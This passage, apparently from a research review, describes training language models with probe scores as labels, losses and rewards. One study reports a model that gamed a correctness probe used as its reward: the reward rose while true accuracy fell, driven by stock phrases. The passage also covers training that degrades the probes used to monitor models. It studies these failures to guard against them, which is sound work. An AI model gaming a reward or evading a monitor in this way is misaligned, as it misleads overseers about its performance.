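A separate experiment in the study did train the model on a written intermediate step. Qwen3-8B learned to update a FEN position after a move, and got 61.3 percent of positions exactly right when it worked in FEN throughout. When it learned to convert the position to a diagram, make the move there and convert the result back, it got 91.2 percent right. When it learned the two conversions and the diagram move as separate tasks, it got only 0.3 percent right on the combined task, so it had to practise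 the whole sequence to use the intermediate step.

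## Using probe scores as labels or rewards instead

A probe can also guide training without a loss on the hidden states. Researchers can write its scores into the training texts, or use them to decide which of the model's own responses to make more likely. Both uses act directly on the text, so the outcome depends heavily on how good the scores are as targets.

### Probe scores as stated confidence

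In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two reasoning models factual questions and had them state a confidence from 1 to 100 with each answer. The models were usually far too confident. A linear probe on the last token after the chain of thought and before the answer gave much better estimates of whether the answer would be right. The researchers trained the probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and tested it on new TriviaQA questions and three other question sets.

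They measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |average confidence in bin b − share of right answers in bin b|

where n_b of the n answers fall in bin b. Suppose a model states 90 percent for 60 answers, 30 of them right, and 50 percent for 40 answers, 16 of them right. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. A model could reach an ECE of 0 by always stating its overall accuracy, which would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, so Xi and colleagues also report AUROC.

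Their method, Probe-SD (probe-guided self-distillation), turns the probe's estimates into training text:

1. The reasoning model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times, each time with a chain of thought, an answer and a confidence.
2. A frozen probe reads the hidden state just before each answer and gives a probability p that the answer is right.
3. A program overwrites the stated confidence with 100p, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 100. It makes the same change to any confidence stated in the chain of thought and leaves the rest of the text alone, including wrong answers.
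4. Another language model checks that the wording fits the new number. A response that calls something "definitely true" and then gives a confidence of 35 fails. At most one response per question passes into the training set.
5. The researchers finetune the base model on 10,000 of these responses. For Qwen3-14B, they give the final confidence number extra weight in the text loss.

In one response, Qwen3-14B named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's probability was 0.665, so the program changed 85 to 66 and kept York. A confidence of 66 is still too high for this answer, but calibration requires only that about two-thirds of the answers with that confidence are right.

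After finetuning, the model states its confidence without the probe. The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B on the three question sets outside the training domain.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Right answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 | 25.8 |
| Original model, confidence rescaled to fit TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 | 25.8 |
| Probe-SD without relabelling | 0.522 | 0.723 | 28.1 |
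| Measured accuracy as the label | 0.227 | 0.747 | 27.8 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 | 25.8 |
| Probe-SD | 0.113 | 0.783 | 27.9 |
| Probe-SD with one average label per question | 0.099 | 0.785 | 28.0 |

Probe-SD's labels improve the model's stated confidence but change its accuracy by less than one point. Finetuning on the same kind of responses without relabelling left ECE at 0.522, so the labels account for nearly all of its drop. Accuracy rose about two points over the original model with or without the labels, and Xi and colleagues attribute this gain to starting from the base model.

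This probe would have been a poor guide to better answers anyway, because it mainly separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Among several answers to the same question, its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was only 0.650, and picking the highest-scoring answer worked about as well as a majority vote.

A model can also learn calibrated confidence without a probe. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains the final confidence number directly on whether the answer was right. In a single run, it came close to Probe-SD on ECE and beat it on AUROC. But when a response also stated a confidence in the chain of thought, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28.0 percent of cases for ConfTuner, compared with 0.1 percent for Probe-SD.

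### Why a less accurate label can work better

An alternative to a probe label is measured accuracy, the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that were right. It estimates the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe does, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated model than training on probe labels did.

Xi and colleagues made two hybrid sets of labels to find out why. The first set ranked the training responses by measured accuracy but took its values from the probe labels, and it barely changed the ECE outside the training domain, from 0.228 to 0.233. The second used the probe's ranking with values from measured accuracy, and it lowered the ECE to 0.145. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from how it ranked the responses.

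Their explanation is that a model can learn the probe's ranking more easily than one based on measured accuracy, because the probe computes its ranking from the model's hidden states. Suppose two obscure questions produce similar hidden states, but the model always gets one right and the other wrong. The probe gives both a middling score, which the finetuned model can learn from what the questions have in common. Measured accuracy gives one the highest label and the other the lowest. The model can fit these labels only by memorising the two questions, which doesn't help with new ones.

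The finetuned models fit labels with the probe's ranking more closely, as this explanation predicts. The pattern also held on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The typical error in estimating a training question's accuracy was 0.066 for measured accuracy and 0.255 for the probe. But models finetuned on the probe's labels had an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.109 for those finetuned on measured accuracy.

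Probe labels can't correct errors that the hidden states don't reveal. When the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave that answer an average probability of 0.67.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) used probe scores as confidence targets for finetuning eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. After finetuning, the stated confidence of the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters recovered 91 to 115 percent of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers. At 70 billion parameters, two-stage training closed 66 percent of the gap, with confidence measured from the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the written number.

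An earlier experiment shows that the choice of training examples can ruin such labels. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli finetuned Gemma 3 4B to state its measured accuracy over ten samples as its confidence. The preregistered plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the labels were close to 95 percent. The AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Restoring the other questions raised it to 0.774, although the model then almost always stated either 5 or 95 percent.

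Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by about 7.5 points in both versions. The first version trained only on right answers, so the wrong answers in the second version's training data were probably not the main cause. Anyone who finetunes a model's stated confidence should therefore also check the accuracy of its answers.

### Training a smaller model on a probe's outputs

Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, normally by copying the teacher's output probabilities. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) describes Probe-KD, in which the student instead copies the probabilities from a probe on the teacher's hidden states. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the main student was an 86-million-parameter classifier that picks one of several options.

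They trained a small nonlinear probe on the right answers, using the last token's hidden states from all 28 layers. They then froze the probe and trained the student on

0.7 × KL(probe's probabilities, student's probabilities) + 0.3 × log-loss on the right answer

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the probe's. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent on four multiple-choice tests.

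| Student's training | AQuA-RAT | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 29.3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| Teacher's output probabilities | 26.6 | 50.9 | 74.4 | 24.5 | 44.1 |
| Probe's probabilities | 29.4 | 50.1 | 75.1 | 30.7 | 46.3 |

Training the student on the probe's scores worked better than training it on the teacher's output, by 2.2 points on average. It also made the student less overconfident. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, the student's average confidence was 35.5 percent with the probe's scores and 48 percent with the teacher's output, both well above its accuracy.

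But the probe was itself trained on the correct answers, and training the student on those answers alone worked about as well. Brown and Russell write that Probe-KD consistently matches or exceeds training on the answers across all four tests, but in their results it is 2.2 points behind on ARC-Challenge and 1.1 behind on MMLU. A probe might be more useful for labelling questions that have no recorded answers. Their experiment didn't test this, because every student trained on questions with known answers.

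### Lowering a probe's score

A probe score used as a label is a value for the model to match, so a low score can be as useful as a high one. A penalty or reward instead pushes the score in the same direction on every example.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried a penalty on Gemma-3-1B, in a version without alignment training. They fitted linear probes to predict whether a response was toxic, with labels from a separate text classifier. They then finetuned the model on 10,000 toxic online comments with the objective

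text loss + λσ(z)

where σ(z) is a frozen probe's toxicity probability and λ was 1. The aim was to learn from the comments without becoming more toxic.

This looks like probe-loss finetuning, but the gradient at the hidden state is different. For the penalty, it is

λσ(z)(1 − σ(z))w

while the log-loss with a true label y gives (σ(z) − y)w before weighting. Suppose z = 2, so the probe's toxicity probability is 0.88. The penalty's gradient is about 0.105w for any text, and training lowers the score whether or not the text is toxic. With true labels, the gradient is 0.88w for a harmless text and −0.12w for a toxic one. Training then lowers the harmless text's score and raises the toxic text's.

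The log-loss is therefore lower when hidden states separate toxic texts from harmless ones. The penalty can fall if training shifts all hidden states by the same amount along −w, even if the model still writes the same words.

On 100 test prompts, ordinary finetuning raised the number of toxic responses from 22 to 38, and finetuning with the penalty raised it to 35. A difference between two separate samples of this size would have to be about 13 responses to be statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the penalty helped. The text loss also worked against the penalty, because it trained the model to reproduce toxic comments.

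### Choosing preferred responses with a probe

Wehner and Fritz also used their probes for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The model wrote five responses to each prompt. The one with the lowest toxicity score became the chosen response, and the one with the highest became the rejected response. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(0.1 × [log(P(chosen)/P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))])

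where P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ is the probability under the original model. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The probe selects the pairs, but no gradient passes through it.

The number of toxic responses fell from 23 in 100 to 14 with one probe and 15 with ten. It fell to 11 with the text classifier as the judge, so the probes had no visible advantage over the classifier. Wehner and Fritz expected this, because toxicity is easy to recognise in writing. They ran each version once, and even the fall from 23 to 14 is slightly too small to be statistically significant if the two sets of responses count as independent samples.

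The preference runs' results look better than the penalty runs', but the comparison is not a fair test of the two ways of using a probe, because the penalty runs trained on toxic comments and the preference runs trained on the model's own responses.

### A correctness probe as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, each response gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a correctness probe as the reward in their Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*.

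The task was Countdown, in which a player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a reward from a program that checks the equation. A linear probe applied at the end of the model's reasoning then separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 responses to each problem raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent.

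They then continued training with the probe's probability as the only reward. Over 100 steps, the average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy measured by the checking program fell from 57 to 32 percent. In a second run, which started from a model with no prior reinforcement learning, accuracy on the first answer in each response fell from 29.0 to 7.3 percent.

In the responses the probe learned from, right answers often came with a certain style of writing. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step" and "this works". After training with the checking program, 15 percent of responses contained at least three kinds, and the correlation between the number of kinds and being right was 0.32. After the second probe-reward run, every response contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. In one of those responses, the model was supposed to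 make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, but wrongly gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

An AUROC of 0.98 shows only how well the probe separates right from wrong responses of the kinds it was fitted to. Reinforcement learning changes which responses the model writes, and it favours any that score highly, including wrong ones that the probe mistakes for right. Fitting a probe to true labels does not select for responses that the probe misjudges.

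Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient of a probe-based objective into two parts. For an average score s, it is the average of

s∇log P(text) + ∇s

The term s∇log P(text) makes texts with high scores more likely. The term ∇s changes the hidden states so that the same text gets a higher score. The ∇s term disappears if training treats the score as a constant, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

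Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as a plain number, so no gradient passed through the probe, but accuracy still collapsed. They attribute the collapse to "gradient access" to the probe, but their result shows that blocking the gradient is not enough to prevent it when the probe gives high scores to some wrong answers.

Multiplying the probe's score by the checking program's score prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then receive a reward of at most 0.1, however high the probe's score. Accuracy on first answers was 61.1 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the checking program alone. The difference is not significant when each problem counts once (p ≈ 0.18), so a probe may add little where a reliable checker exists. The probe-reward runs cover only one small model and one task.

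### Probe rewards that helped

Some probe rewards do not make a model worse. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. Two probes found claims in the text and flagged those that were probably false. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two other probes scored the retractions and corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, provided the labels for fitting the probes.

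The complete system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model writing on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore required the probes to keep running after training.

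The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not just become more cautious. Cost is the main argument for this kind of reward. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

Several differences from the Countdown project could explain why accuracy didn't collapse. During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, whereas the Countdown project took hidden states from a model that it updated every round. Prasad and colleagues also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, and used a much larger model. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

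Another solution is to reward accurate scores instead of high ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, trained a separate confidence estimator, a full language model with a linear head on its last hidden state. Leaving out a term for the output format, the reward was

z − (s − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the estimator's score. A wrong answer with a score of 0.99 earns −0.98, and a wrong answer with a score of 0.1 earns −0.01. A right answer with a score of 0.9 earns 0.99. Fooling the estimator therefore lowers the reward.

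Xu and colleagues alternated between training the model and updating the estimator on the model's new responses. Compared with an estimator fitted after ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised AUROC by up to 0.043 on the training tasks and largely preserved the accuracy of the answers. The method needs a correct answer for every training question. The confidence also comes from the estimator, so the model doesn't learn to state it.

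### Testing with fresh probes

Dingeto's drift test showed that a probe can become less accurate even when training doesn't use it. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a probe while a model learned from a coding reward that didn't involve the probe. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered about half of that drop, bringing the score to 0.792.

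Training on a probe's score can add to this damage. Fel and colleagues found that passing the gradient through the score made the original probe much less reliable, even when training had suppressed the unwanted behaviour. Newly fitted linear probes could still detect the concept in most settings. The original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through the score.

The toxicity study had similar results. With the penalty, the training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary finetuning, but a fresh probe reached 0.973. After preference training with one probe, that probe scored 0.977 and fresh probes scored 0.926, whereas fresh probes scored only 0.770 after preference training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs with a probe encourages the model to preserve the information the probe uses, but each version was run only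 once, so the difference could be noise.

Fitting a probe to true labels during finetuning should instead make the property easier for newly trained probes to detect, as it did in Dingeto's models.

Researchers disagree about whether to refit a probe during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen, continuously updated and newly retrained probes, and concludes that refitting to the changed hidden states matters most. Fel and colleagues got less harmful responses from a fixed direction than from continuously updated probes, at the same level of usefulness. These findings are compatible, because Fel and colleagues applied the fixed direction to a frozen copy of the original model, whose hidden states for a given text don't change, so the direction doesn't need refitting.

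Models can learn to defeat a probe used in their training, so a good score from that probe is weak evidence of success. A better test uses new responses from the trained model, labeled without the probe, for example by a checking program. The researcher fits a new probe on some of these responses and compares it with the old probe on the rest. If only the old probe fails, the model still encodes the information linearly, but in a different form. If both fail, a small nonlinear probe is worth trying, because Fel and colleagues found that a quadratic probe could still detect a concept after some methods of removing it.

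Labels for a new probe can be cheap. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 3,766 labels for a reward probe cost about $2.43.

However, a fresh probe can't replace checking the text. During reinforcement learning, researchers should regularly score a sample of responses without the probe. In the first Countdown run, this would have revealed the problem by step 40, when the probe's average score was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.53.

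### Choosing an approach

A probe loss suits a task like number comparison, where researchers know the right text and the model may need a clearer hidden state to produce it. Probe labels suit training a model to state its confidence, because ordinary training texts don't show what confidence it should state. A probe reward is worth considering when checking every response would take too much time or money, provided that researchers can still check a sample.

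| Approach | What training changes | Labels needed | What improved | What failed or stayed weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe loss for number comparison | LoRA weights and the probe | Right answers | Written accuracy, by 3.22 points on average | Two of seven models had no clear gain |
| Probe-SD | A base model, through relabelled text | Right or wrong, to fit the probe | ECE outside the training domain, from 0.542 to 0.113 | The labels did not improve answers |
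| Probe-targeted confidence finetuning | LoRA weights, through confidence targets | Right or wrong, to fit the probe | Confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as the probe at 7 to 32 billion parameters | About a third of the gap remained at 70 billion |
| Probe-KD | A separate small model | Right answers | Accuracy, by 2.2 points over copying the teacher's output | No average gain over training on right answers alone |
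| Toxicity penalty | LoRA weights, through a frozen probe | Toxicity ratings, to fit the probe | Nothing clear (38 to 35 toxic responses in 100) | The training probe became slightly less accurate |
| Preference pairs chosen by a probe | LoRA weights, through pairs of responses | Toxicity ratings, to fit the probe | Toxic responses, from 23 to 14 in 100 | No advantage over a text classifier |
| Correctness probe as the only reward | The model, through reinforcement learning | Right or wrong, to fit the probe | Only the probe's own score | Accuracy fell from 57 to 32 percent |
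| Probe rewards for correcting claims | The model, through reinforcement learning | Fact-checked claims and corrections, to fit the probes | 58 percent fewer false claims with the full system | Only 10 percent fewer without the probes running |
| Reward for accurate confidence estimates | The model and the estimator in turn | Right answers throughout training | The estimator's AUROC, by up to 0.043 | The model does not learn to state its confidence |
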